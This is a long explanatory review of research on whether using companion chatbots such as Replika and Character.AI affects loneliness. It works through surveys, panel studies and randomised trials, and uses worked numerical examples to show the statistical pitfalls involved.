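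The engaging voice differed from text in warmth and speed as well as in the time people spent with it. A pleasant voice could have comforted people while the extra minutes harmed them, with the two effects cancelling out. The gap in minutes may also be smaller than estimated, because the team's rule for estimating time probably undercounts typing more than speech.

A trial that assigned people different amounts of chatbot use would avoid most of these problems. Researchers could give everyone the same chatbot, ask half to use it for five minutes a day and half for thirty, and compare the two groups as assigned. The difference in use would be about fourteen times as large as the difference between the text and engaging-voice groups, and voice would not affect the comparison.

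### Surveys of companion users

The trial's participants were mostly doing what the researchers had asked. People who choose to use companion chatbots often spend far longer with them, and two surveys have examined such users. Both are cross-sectional, meaning that each person answered the questions only once. Because there is no starting score to adjust for, the results can reflect long-standing differences between people as well as every kind of self-selection present in the trial.

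A team at the MIT Media Lab surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and built a statistical model that accounted for about half of the variation in their loneliness. Session length did not directly predict loneliness. The factors that mattered in the model were neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel low), the size of a person's social network, and problematic use.

Heavy use could still make people lonelier without affecting loneliness directly. Suppose each extra hour of daily use adds 0.3 points to a person's problematic use, and each point of problematic use adds 0.2 points of loneliness. An extra hour then makes people 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 points lonelier. A model that already includes problematic use will show no separate effect of hours, because the whole effect passes through problematic use. The same could happen in a model that includes people's social networks, if those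 who spend their evenings with a chatbot gradually lose touch with friends.

Leaving those factors out could be just as misleading. Researchers should adjust for network size if having few friends leads people to use chatbots heavily, but not if heavy use causes them to lose friends. When people answer all the survey questions on the same day, researchers can't tell which came first. Adjusting for neuroticism is easier to justify, because it is a fairly stable trait that most users would have had long before they downloaded a chatbot.

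The team also sorted the users into seven types, including "socially fulfilled dependent users", who depended on their chatbots but had satisfying social lives, and "lonely moderate users", who were lonely but didn't use chatbots especially heavily. Emotional dependence and loneliness therefore don't always go together, and an average over all users could hide groups for whom the chatbot plays quite different roles. But with 404 people, there are only about 58 per type, and sorting methods of this kind will divide almost any set of people into groups. Another sample might produce a different number of types. The survey also doesn't show whether people stay in their type, so a socially fulfilled dependent user could later become lonely.

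In a 2026 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Yutong Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. According to *People With AI Friends Feel Worse*, heavy use of these companions was associated with lower emotional well-being. The researchers asked people to choose their main reason for using the service from productivity, curiosity, entertainment and companionship. A single answer can't describe someone who started for entertainment and continued for companionship, so they also asked people to explain their reasons in their own words.

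The researchers supported this with 4,363 conversations from 244 users who agreed to share them. The conversations averaged about 95 messages each (413,509 in total), far more than a simple request needs. However, only 22% of the people surveyed shared their logs, and users with embarrassing conversations were presumably less willing to do so. The sample may therefore underrepresent the most intense relationships.

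The two surveys don't necessarily conflict. Well-being is broader than loneliness, Character.AI users may differ from companion users in general, and the MIT team's finding holds only after adjustment for problematic use and the other factors. Without that adjustment, heavy use could correlate with low well-being in both groups.

Surveys of current users also leave out everyone who has quit. One person may delete a companion app after making new friends, and another because it was making her miserable. If people tend to quit once they feel better, the remaining long-term users will look worse off than newcomers, even if the chatbot has harmed none of them. If people tend to quit once they feel worse, the survey will miss many of those the chatbot harmed.

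## Following the same people over months

A one-time survey can't show whether someone became lonely before or after they started using a chatbot heavily. A panel study can, because researchers ask the same people the same questions several times. If heavy use makes people lonelier, those who increase their use should tend to be lonelier at the next survey. If loneliness drives use, those who become lonelier should tend to be using chatbots more by the next survey. Both could be true, so researchers usually test for both at once.

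### The cross-lagged model

Their usual tool is the cross-lagged model, a pair of equations. One predicts loneliness and the other predicts use, and each draws on both quantities at the previous survey, or wave:

Lₜ = k + a·Lₜ₋₁ + b·Uₜ₋₁ + e

Uₜ = m + c·Uₜ₋₁ + d·Lₜ₋₁ + f

L is a person's loneliness score and U is how much they use the chatbot. The subscript t marks the current wave and t − 1 the previous one. The constants k and m set the general level, and a and c measure how strongly each quantity persists from one wave to the next. The errors e and f cover everything the equations leave out.

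The claim about harm concerns b. If b is 0.01 points per minute, and two people are equally lonely in January but one uses a chatbot ten minutes a day more than the other, the heavier user will on average be 0.1 points lonelier in May. The reverse effect, d, is how much more a lonelier person will later use the chatbot than a less lonely person who started with the same use.

In this form of the model, lasting differences between people can look like effects of use. Suppose Ruth's neighbour Nadia is shy, usually scores 3.0 for loneliness, and always uses a chatbot for an hour a day. In January she answers the questionnaire after a pleasant weekend and scores 2.6. In May she is back at 3.0. The equation compares her with other people who scored 2.6 in January, most of whom use chatbots less and usually score about 2.6. Her return to normal will look like an effect of her hour a day. With enough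 people like Nadia in the sample, b will be above zero even if chatbot use never affected anyone.

To avoid this, researchers can split each score into the person's usual level and that wave's departure from it, and apply the equations only to the departures. This version, called the random-intercept cross-lagged model, needs at least three waves because two scores are too few to separate a lasting level from a temporary change.

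Ruth's scores over three waves show how it works.

| | January | May | September | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1 to 4) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Minutes of use a day | 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 |

If we take the averages as her usual levels, in May she was 0.1 points less lonely than usual and used the chatbot for 10 minutes more than usual. Suppose a is 0.2 and b is 0.02. Her expected departure in September is then

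0.2 × (−0.1) + 0.02 × 10 = 0.18 points.

Her actual departure was 0.4, so the remaining 0.22 is error. Nadia's use never departs from its usual level, so she provides no evidence about whether changes in use matter. Ruth alone provides very little, so researchers estimate b from hundreds or thousands of people.

The gap between surveys also limits what a panel study can detect. If Ruth becomes lonely in March and starts talking to a chatbot in April, surveys in January and May would record both changes in May, so neither would seem to come first. Surveys four months apart could also miss an effect that builds up and fades within a few weeks.

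### A year of surveys in four countries

Folk and Dunn surveyed people four times over a year, four months apart, for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* According to Hedrih, 2,149 adults answered at least one survey. Half lived in the United Kingdom, 28% in the United States, 14% in Canada and 8% in Australia, and their average age was 40.

Social chatbot use predicted more emotional isolation four months later, and isolation also predicted more use. On the broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected tended to use chatbots more at the next wave, but chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected later. The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore firmer than the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier, which depends on a single question about isolation.

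Folk and Dunn write in their abstract that increased use "predicted" more isolation, which is as much as a survey can support. The Association for Psychological Science goes further, reporting that increased use "led to" more isolation. The abstract gives the direction of each link but not its size, so it doesn't show whether anyone would notice the change.

It also matters whether "more isolated" means more isolated than other people or than usual. The abstract's phrase "increased social chatbot use predicted increased loneliness" suggests changes within a person. Hedrih's description of people who felt more isolated "at one time point" could mean either. People like Nadia could explain part of the result if Folk and Dunn compared people with one another, but not if they separated out each person's usual level.

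Loneliness and chatbot use are unlikely to have simply risen together over the year, because the average frequency of social chatbot use did not change significantly.

Dropout is a more serious concern. Only 979 people (46%) completed all four surveys and another 466 completed three, so about a third answered just one or two. Suppose some lonely people used a chatbot heavily, then made friends and stopped both using the chatbot and answering the surveys. The remaining sample would contain too few heavy users who became less lonely, and the link between heavy use and later loneliness would look stronger than it is. Dropout could also hide harm if the people who became most isolated stopped answering.

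If 26% to 30% of the 1,445 people with at least three surveys used chatbots socially in a given wave, as in the whole sample, that is only about 375 to 435 people. Like Nadia's, the use of those who never did so doesn't change. Because the analysis was exploratory, testing the same link in a second panel, with a method chosen beforehand, would give much stronger evidence than reanalysing this one.

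### A year with Character.AI

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adults in the United States who already used Character.AI, a companion service, and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how intensively people used chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how much they confided in them. Their measure of well-being covered life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, belonging and support.

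The paper's subtitle, which says that sustained AI companionship "predicts lower well-being through lower human interaction", overstates the link between earlier use and later well-being. After adjusting for earlier well-being and later use, the team found that people whose use was one standard deviation (SD) more intense at the first survey had well-being 0.03 SD lower at the second, a difference that chance could easily produce (standardised direct association −0.03, p = 0.51).

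The significant result is an indirect association. People who used chatbots intensively at the first survey tended to do so at the second (coefficient 0.43), and people who used them intensively at the second survey had slightly lower well-being in that same survey. Multiplying the two coefficients gives the indirect association, which was again −0.03 but this time significant (p = 0.025), so the second coefficient must have been about −0.07. That coefficient links two answers from the same questionnaire, so low well-being may have caused the intensive use. The main models don't test this because they include no path from earlier well-being to later use.

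The evidence about human contact has the same weakness, because Zhang and colleagues asked about time with other people only at the second survey. People who used chatbots more intensively at that survey spent less time with others in person (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (about 0.14). But these results can't show that time with others fell, let alone that it fell after chatbot use rose. The more intensive users may always have spent less time with other people.

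The panel does show the order in which different kinds of use develop. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start used them more for companionship a year later (0.32), even after adjustment for earlier companionship use. Of the 331 people still using chatbots, 173 described the relationship in terms of companionship at the first survey and 217 at the second.

Only 439 of the original participants (37%) returned, mainly because almost 60% of the original group were no longer active on Prolific, the website used to recruit them. About nine in ten of those the team could still reach took part again. But people who had higher well-being or used chatbots more intensively were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for this statistically, which works only as well as their model of who returns. They also kept 108 returning participants who had stopped using chatbots, counting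 their use as zero, which is an advantage over surveys that question only current users.

### Adolescents and students

Long-term evidence about adolescents is "especially limited", according to the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*. The clearest result it describes comes from a Chinese panel that twice surveyed 3,843 adolescents, whose average age was 13. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. The share who counted as dependent rose from 17% to 24%. *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors* describes the same one-way pattern and reports that using AI to escape problems or for social reasons partly explained the link.

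A sample of nearly 4,000 would usually detect a standardised effect of about 0.05, so the lack of a link from dependence to later mental health counts against a large harm over that interval. It is only weak evidence about loneliness, a different outcome, or about hours of use. With only two waves, researchers can't separate each adolescent's usual level of distress or dependence from temporary changes. The link from distress to dependence might mean that generally unhappy children tend to become more dependent, rather than that children turn to AI when they become unhappy.

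It is also unclear what these dependence scales measure, because some may mix emotional dependence with practical reliance, as *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* points out. A boy who can't finish his homework without a chatbot and a boy who can't sleep without talking to one could get similar scores, even though we would expect different outcomes for them.

This may explain a surprising result from university students. The three-wave study *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* tested whether dependent students would avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings more and then become more anxious. Instead, the more dependent students avoided them less, which predicted slightly less anxiety. The researchers warn against concluding that dependence protects people. Their dependence scale includes feeling insecure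 without AI and worrying about being replaced by it, and high scores may partly reflect working hard on courses.

The scoping review cites a meta-analysis in which Dong and colleagues combined 21 papers and found that chatbot use predicted more loneliness and loneliness predicted more chatbot use. This agrees with Folk and Dunn's result for emotional isolation. But combining studies mainly reduces chance error, and if the same kind of self-selection affects most of them, it will affect the average too.

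### Replika users before and after their first post

Researchers can look at what people wrote before and after they started using a chatbot, instead of sending out questionnaires. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with Reddit posts in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, a study led from Aalto University in Finland and presented at CHI in 2026. They found 3,451 people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" in the main Replika forum, and collected everything those people had posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post in any Replika forum.

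The researchers compared these people with three other groups. One posted in forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, another in forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and the last in forums about films or cute animals, without discussing AI assistants. People in the last group had no adoption date, so the researchers gave each an artificial one.

To make the groups more alike, the team used propensity score matching. A statistical model estimated each person's probability of being in the Replika group from how often they posted, which words they used, and how often they expressed distress during the year before. The researchers then compared people with similar probabilities. This left 1,984 Replika users, so the results exclude more than 40% of the original group, including those who least resembled anyone in the comparison groups.

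Finally, they subtracted each comparison group's change from the Replika users' change. Classifiers had estimated the share of each person's posts that expressed loneliness, suicidal thoughts and other kinds of distress. The table gives the extra change among Replika users. The paper reports these figures in per cent, but they are probably percentage points, since the outcomes are shares of posts.

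| Posts expressing | Against users of ChatGPT and similar | Against voice assistant users | Against people not posting about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.39 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Depression | 1.28 | 1.83 | 1.67 |
| Anxiety | 0.68 | 0.28 (not significant) | 0.54 |

On that reading, a rise of 0.58 is about one extra lonely post in every 170. Yuan and colleagues also report that Replika users expressed between 63% and 106% more loneliness than the matched groups. Such a large relative increase is compatible with the small absolute one because lonely posts are rare. A rise from 5 to 10 lonely posts in every 1,000 doubles their share but adds only half a percentage point.

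Part of the increase may come from where people were posting. By definition, everyone in the Replika group began posting in Replika forums only after their start date. People go to these forums to discuss companionship, and in one post that the paper paraphrases, a user asks whether Replika could help with loneliness after losing friends. The researchers don't mention removing such posts from the analysis. Someone could feel as lonely as they did the year before and still write about it more because they had found a place to discuss it. Repeating the analysis using only posts from other forums would help test this explanation.

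The start date is also uncertain, because it marks a person's first post about Replika rather than their first conversation with it. Some people will have used the app for months before posting. Others may have first posted because something had gone wrong. Yuan and colleagues mention that Replika caused widespread distress when it abruptly removed erotic role play, and someone who first posted to complain about that would seem to have become distressed after adopting the app.

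### Adopting a companion during a crisis

An even more basic problem is that people often start using a companion when their lives are getting worse. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 of a man's posts normally express loneliness. His partner leaves him, and for the next eight months the figure is 30. One month after the breakup he downloads Replika and posts about it. In the year before that post, his average is

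(11 × 10 + 1 × 30) / 12 ≈ 11.7 lonely posts per 1,000,

and in the year after it is

(7 × 30 + 5 × 10) / 12 ≈ 21.7.

His average has risen by 10 posts per 1,000, or 1 percentage point, even if Replika had no effect on him. If the same happened to half of new users and the other half didn't change, the overall average would rise by half a point, about as much as Yuan and colleagues found for loneliness.

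Matching wouldn't prevent this. His average for the year before is only slightly above normal, so the researchers would match him with someone who is usually a little gloomy but whose partner hasn't left. Subtracting the comparison group's change removes lasting differences between people and changes that affect everyone, but not the effect of his breakup, which is new and affects only him. The method is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without Replika. The researchers inspected smoothed graphs of the year before adoption and saw no systematic divergence, but smoothing could easily hide one bad month at the end of the year.

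The error would be reversed if he had downloaded Replika seven months after the breakup. Most of the bad period would then fall in the year before the download, and his recovery would make the app look helpful. The authors acknowledge that they can't rule out life events and that their study can't establish causation.

The researchers also interviewed 18 American users of companion apps, recruited from Reddit and Facebook groups. One man had a chatbot based on a celebrity play his girlfriend, but only after he had lost his partner. Another used a fictional character to practise talking to a friend, because their conversations kept fizzling out. A young woman, by contrast, said she no longer saw the need for a circle of friends, and that when she tried to spend more time with people, she ended up alone in bed talking to Replika. The interviews make it plausible that companions help some people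 socially and lead others to withdraw. But with only 18 volunteers describing their experiences from memory, we can't tell which is more common or what would have happened to them without the app.

### When use rises first but does no harm

Even a panel that gets the order of events right can lead to the wrong conclusion about their cause. Suppose Ruth's relationship starts to fail in March. In April she asks a chatbot several times whether she should stay. This would count as social use in Folk and Dunn's surveys, which included advice on life decisions. She and her partner separate in July, and by September she feels isolated. Surveys in January, May and September would show her use rising first and her loneliness rising later. Both are changes from her own usual level, so the random-intercept model wouldn't remove them. Enough people like her would make b positive even though the chatbot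 harmed none of them.

Folk and Dunn asked about major life events, including breakups. According to Hedrih, people who had been through a breakup tended to feel less socially connected four months later, but not to use chatbots more. This counts against the idea that breakups lead to both lower social connection and more chatbot use. Ruth's case is different, because her use rose before the breakup. Adjusting for the separation in July could remove much of the false effect, but a couple who stop speaking without separating have no breakup to report. An illness could produce the same pattern if someone asks a chatbot how to cope with it in spring and is too unwell to see friends by autumn.

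More frequent surveys wouldn't solve this, because Ruth's use did rise before her loneliness. Weekly questionnaires would confirm that order and make the wrong explanation more convincing. To separate the chatbot's effect from that of the failing relationship, researchers would need people's chatbot use to depend on something unrelated to their relationships, such as a coin toss.

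## Assigning people to start using a chatbot

Several research teams have randomly assigned some volunteers to talk to a chatbot every day and the rest either to do a different task or to carry on as usual. In some of these trials the chatbot made people less lonely, in the largest it made them lonelier, and in others it made no detectable difference.

### A stranger, a chatbot or a diary

UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial in which Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at UBC gave 296 first-semester students a small daily task for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student they didn't know. Some chatted with Sam, a chatbot the researchers had designed to act like a caring friend. The others wrote one sentence a day in a diary. All of them filled in the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the trial and again on day 15.

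Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a stranger and by about 2% in the other two groups, including those who texted a chatbot, according to *Singurătatea nu se tratează cu AI*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. Students exchanged about eight to ten messages a day whether their partner was a person or a chatbot, so the number of messages doesn't explain the gap.

These figures support three different verdicts on the same chatbot.

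| Chatbot users compared with | Difference in percentage points | Apparent effect of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves two weeks earlier | −2 | Slightly less lonely |
| Diary writers | −2 − (−2) = 0 | None |
| Students texting a stranger | −2 − (−9) = +7 | Lonelier |

The comparison with two weeks earlier is the least useful, because new students may become less lonely anyway as they settle in. The same problem may affect a pilot programme in New York, where nearly 1,000 older adults reported feeling less lonely after talking to a chatbot. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) mentions no comparison group for the pilot.

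The other two comparisons are both sound, but which one suits Ruth depends on what she would do without the chatbot. The diary group is the better comparison if she would otherwise spend the ten minutes on a solitary pastime. If she would message a friend instead, the texting group is closer, and she misses out on the benefit of that contact even though the chatbot itself does her no harm. The researchers warn that their study doesn't show that chatbots make people lonelier.

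The percentages are a poor measure of the size of an improvement because they depend on how researchers score the scale. A student whose total drops from 45 to 41 on the usual 20-to-80 scoring has improved by 9%. Some researchers give each answer 0 to 3 points instead of 1 to 4, so the same student would go from 25 to 21 and improve by 16%.

beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reprints the abstract, which contains no test statistics, but the group sizes give a rough idea of the trial's precision. If scores have an SD of 10 points and students' starting scores correlate at 0.8 with their final ones, a trial with about 99 students in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.4 points. The gap between 9% and 2% would be about 3 points for students who began at 45, so the trial could plausibly detect it. But if Sam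 had lowered loneliness by one point more than a diary did, the researchers would have missed the difference about four times in five.

UBC News reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely. That describes the change within each group, and a significant fall in loneliness in one group alongside a non-significant fall in another doesn't establish that the two groups differ. The abstract states only that texting a peer "may be more effective". If both members of each pair took part in the trial, one friendly pair improves two scores, so the 99 texters would provide less information than 99 people who had no contact with each other.

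Li suggests that the students benefited from having someone to care for. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to return empathy to a person. The trial didn't vary how much care students could give, so Li's explanation remains a hypothesis. A simpler explanation is that the students who texted a person made a new acquaintance at their own university, whom they could meet for coffee or recognise in a lecture. They were also the most likely to keep up their daily task after the trial ended. A stranger in another country might not have helped as much.

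### Relief after each conversation

In the daily surveys, students did report less negative mood after chatting with Sam than others did after writing in their diaries. Earlier experiments had found similar boosts from short conversations. Li's team wanted to know whether such boosts lead to lasting relief, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*, and found that they didn't over two weeks.

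The best-known evidence for short-term relief comes from several experiments with companion chatbots in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). The version published in 2026 reports that talking with a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking with a person, and more than watching YouTube. In a longer experiment, people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week and felt less lonely after the sessions. Feeling heard seemed to account for much of the relief. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?* describes the benefit as significant "at least for a short time" when the chatbot had been programmed to respond with empathy.

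This result and Li's can both be true, because the studies measured different things. De Freitas and colleagues measured how people felt just after a conversation, and a person only matched the chatbot. Li and colleagues asked about loneliness in general after two weeks, and a person beat the chatbot. A student who texts the same classmate for two weeks may make a friend, while someone who chats with a stranger once has company for only a quarter of an hour.

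A person can grow lonelier over time even if every chat relieves their loneliness. Suppose Ruth's loneliness is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Each evening a chat lowers it by 7 points, but by the next evening it has risen to 0.2 points above its level before that chat. If the app asked her at the end of each chat, she would report feeling better all 28 times in a four-week trial, yet she would finish the trial 5.6 points lonelier than she began.

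The drift of 0.2 points a day might come from the chatbot or from something else in her life, and her ratings don't show which. To find out, researchers have to measure people's loneliness well away from their conversations with the chatbot and compare it with that of people who had no such conversations.

### A month of personal conversations in France

Fréget, Reshef and Senik made this comparison on a much larger scale in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026). Osmonbekov gives the number of participants as 12,365, all French adults. The researchers asked half to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. By the end, these people were lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed in mood than the comparison group. They also ate more dinners alone.

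Osmonbekov adds that they spent less time in person with friends and family. The trial's *Questionnaire* asks how often people met friends or relatives from outside their household in the past week, so the finding is probably about how often they met, not for how long.

The abstract gives the direction of these effects, but neither it nor the press account gives their size. With so many participants, the effects could be very small. In a public plan written before the trial, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the researchers expected to recruit 10,000 people and lose a fifth of them, which would still give them an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 SD. If a fifth of the 12,365 participants dropped out, an effect of about 0.04 SD would be statistically significant.

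To see how small that is, suppose the number of dinners people eat alone each week has an SD of 2.5. An effect of 0.04 SD is then 0.1 dinners a week, or one extra dinner alone every ten weeks. On a loneliness question answered from 0 to 10, with the same SD, it would be equivalent to one person in ten answering one point higher. The true effects may be several times as large, but a statistically significant result in a trial of this size doesn't mean anyone would notice the change.

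#### Compliance and dropout

The plan compares everyone assigned to the conversations with everyone in the other group, whether or not they did as the researchers asked. This preserves the benefit of random assignment but dilutes the effect. The abstract reports only that the assignment raised social and emotional use of AI "substantially". Suppose it raised the average number of days with a personal conversation from 4 to 16, and the effect on loneliness was 0.04 SD. If every extra day had the same effect, going from no conversations to one every day would raise loneliness by

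0.04 × 28 / 12 ≈ 0.09 SD.

Participants counted the number of days themselves. The researchers never saw the conversations, which protected people's privacy but meant that no one could independently check whether a participant had discussed something serious, such as a divorce, or only exchanged pleasantries.

Dropout matters more here than it would in a trial that found a large effect. Suppose 82% of the comparison group answered the final survey but only 78% of the chatbot group did, perhaps because daily conversations were a chore. The missing people might be unusually lonely or unusually content. To see how much this could change the result, the researchers planned to use a method called Lee bounds. They would remove people from the group with the higher response rate until the two rates matched, which in this example means removing about 5% of the comparison group's respondents. They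 would calculate the effect once without the loneliest 5% and once without the least lonely 5%.

If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, removing 5% from one end moves the group's average by about 0.11 SD. If a study estimates a harm of 0.04 SD, the true effect could then be anywhere from a benefit of 0.07 SD to a harm of 0.15 SD. A dropout gap of four percentage points could therefore leave the direction of a small effect in doubt. The researchers had found no such gap in a pilot with 1,000 people, but if a fifth of the participants dropped out, a pilot of that size would reliably detect only gaps of about seven points or more.

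#### What the comparison group did

The comparison group used AI as usual. On the questionnaire, they had to note each day whether they had discussed anything personal with a chatbot, so both groups kept a record. Some of them must have had such conversations. In January, the month the trial began, CRÉDOC (2026), a French centre for research on living conditions, found that 23% of people under 40 had an AI friend, an AI lover or psychological support from AI. The trial therefore measures the effect of having more personal conversations with AI, on a mixture of people who already had some and people who were new to them.

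The researchers asked the chatbot group to talk to the chatbot every day about their lives, and the suggested topics included their feelings and worries. The comparison group only had to note whether such a conversation had taken place. Spending a few minutes on your worries every day might make you gloomier even without a chatbot, and the trial can't separate that effect from the chatbot's. A third group writing about the same topics in a private diary would have made that possible.

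Louis Fréget told Osmonbekov that a conversation with AI might prolong rumination or reinforce a grievance, leaving a person less inclined to call somebody or go out to dinner. The plan lists this as one of several possibilities, including the opposite, that talking things through would calm people and improve their relationships. In the questionnaire, people who had discussed conflicts with a chatbot report how far it took their side. Their answers could show whether one-sided support is linked to worse relationships, though self-selection could also produce such a link.

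The order of the questions could also have affected the results. People rated their well-being before answering questions about AI in the first survey, but after answering them in the second. Just before rating how lonely they had been, people in the chatbot group therefore had to recall up to 28 conversations about their feelings and how often they had turned to a chatbot because nobody else was available. The questions about AI might have reminded them of their loneliness more than they reminded the comparison group. Question order is less likely to have affected the finding about dinners, since counting solitary dinners leaves less room for interpretation than rating a feeling.

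The trial has considerable strengths. The researchers chose their outcomes in advance and planned to correct for the number of comparisons, which makes a chance result less likely. The unfavourable effects appeared in both feelings and reported behaviour. People in the chatbot group also rated their conversations as pleasant, and on average more pleasant than the comparison group rated theirs, so dislike of the task doesn't seem to explain the result. Like Ruth in the sawtooth example, they could enjoy the conversations and still end the month lonelier.

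### Replika against word games and counselling

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people in an online trial to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with the chatbot Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Both activities involved typing alone, on apps with similar rewards and adverts. Screenshots from the beginning and end of each session showed that people did their task on 6.6 days a week on average. In all, 155 people finished, and dropout was similar in the two groups.

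Replika users and the players did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a broader measure of belonging and satisfaction with relationships. Replika users did report a stronger wish for company and support on day 7, averaging 1.95 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 1.46 for the players. The gap was about the same on day 14 but had disappeared by day 21. If the difference was real, it could mean that talking to a chatbot makes people want more human company, which might be good for them, or that the chatbot leaves a need unmet.

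People who attributed more human qualities to Replika tended to report that it had improved their relationships. By day 21 this correlation was 0.71, which is very strong for a study of this kind. But those people showed no significant difference in social health. They may have noticed something the scale missed, or people who warm to a chatbot may simply give it a kinder review. (Some players also attributed human qualities to the word games.)

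Guingrich and Graziano found no effect on loneliness, which is compatible with the French result. With about 78 people per group, they had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.45 SD. If the true effect were 0.06 SD, they would have had only about a 7% chance of finding a significant difference, barely above the 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. Their trial makes a large change in either direction over three weeks unlikely, but it had too few people to show whether there was a small one.

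*Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a trial in China in which Xinyuan Lu and Wan Guo randomly divided 120 severely lonely college students into two groups. One group followed a detailed plan for using Replika, which included sharing their emotional state, having deep conversations and completing psychological assessments. The other group attended mental health events and had access to counselling, and the researchers encouraged their teachers to pay attention to them. The two groups began with similar loneliness scores. After one, three and five months, the Replika group was significantly less lonely, and also less socially anxious.

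The main problem is that the two groups were treated unevenly. The Replika group had a structured programme, while much of what the others received was access to services they may not have used. A programme with exercises and regular goals might have helped without a chatbot. Students also knew which group they were in and could probably guess what the researchers hoped to find, as Hedrih points out. It matters less that severely lonely people often improve anyway, because that would have affected both groups.

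It is also unclear from the account how long the benefit lasted without the chatbot. Hedrih mentions both five months "of intervention" and follow-ups at five months. If students were still using Replika when they answered the last survey, the result shows relief during use but provides no evidence about what happens after they stop.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk and colleagues tested whether the kind of chatbot matters. They found a direction in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model, that they could add to make its replies warmer and more relationship-seeking, or subtract to make them cold and formal. They created five versions, ranging from coldest to warmest, and assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one of them for a five-to-ten-minute conversation every weekday for four weeks.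 In this trial, 89% of people finished, compared with 39% in the MIT and OpenAI trial of voice and text.

The "dose" in the title is how strongly the model seeks a relationship, not how many minutes people spend with it. According to the title, both this and the amount of exposure change the model's impact on people. Every participant talked to some version of the model, so the design can show whether a warm chatbot affects people differently from a cold one, but not whether either is better than no chatbot.

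### Whether the designs explain the disagreement

| Trial | Length | Daily dose | Comparison | Starting loneliness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Single sessions, and one week | 15 minutes in the week-long experiment | Another person or YouTube in single sessions | Not given in the abstract | Relief after conversations |
| Li and colleagues | 2 weeks | About 8 to 10 messages | Texting a stranger, or a one-sentence diary | New students, not selected for loneliness | Same as the diary, worse than the stranger |
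| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | At least 10 minutes | Word games | Not selected for loneliness | No significant difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | 5 to 10 minutes on weekdays | Warmer or colder versions of the same model | General British public | Impact varied with warmth and exposure |
| Fréget and colleagues | 4 weeks | One conversation of any length | AI use as usual | Median of 5 on a scale from 3 to 9 in the pilot | Lonelier |
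| Lu and Guo | 5 months | A detailed plan, minutes not reported | Events, counselling and attention from teachers | Severe | Less lonely |

An experiment's length alone doesn't explain the results. Benefits appeared in both the shortest and the longest experiments, while the harm appeared after four weeks. The amount of daily use doesn't explain the results either, because it was small in every trial that reported it.

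The findings on short-term relief appear to conflict because researchers questioned participants at different times. De Freitas and colleagues measured a benefit that could disappear before the next day, and none of the longer trials contradicts it. Sample size explains much of the remaining disagreement. Li and colleagues and Guingrich and Graziano would probably have missed a harm of 0.05 SD, so we would expect their results if the French finding were correct and the effect were small, but also if there were no effect.

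In the smaller trials, the choice of comparison group may have hidden harm. A chatbot could make people lonelier by taking up time they would have spent with others. Ten minutes of Wordle would take up just as much time, so researchers comparing the two would find no difference even if both had harmed people slightly. The French comparison group had almost nothing extra to do, so this kind of harm would show up in that trial.

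But lost time is an unlikely explanation for the French result, because a brief conversation doesn't take up an evening. More plausibly, the conversation removes the reason for meeting someone. If Ruth has already told a chatbot about her awful day, she may no longer feel like ringing her sister. Neither word games nor a one-sentence diary would have that effect, so Li's trial provides some evidence against a large effect of this kind, at least among students surrounded by other people their age.

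Starting loneliness is one possible explanation for the conflict between the French and Chinese trials. Chatbots may help very lonely people and harm everyone else. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of Li's study, similarly suggests that AI companions might be valuable for more isolated people, such as the elderly. This makes sense, since a person with nobody to ring loses little by talking to a chatbot. But the two trials also differ in country, length, comparison group and what people did with the chatbot, and any of these differences could explain the conflict instead.

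The French data could test Dunn's suggestion much better. Fréget and colleagues planned to compare the effect on people who began with low and high loneliness scores, within the same trial and with the same comparison group. If the harm were much smaller or reversed among the loneliest, that would support the suggestion. Until such a comparison is available, the French trial deserves more weight for the general population because it was about a hundred times as large and its comparison group was simpler. Its participants weren't selected for severe loneliness, though, so it doesn't refute Lu and Guo.

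### Why beginners may differ from heavy users

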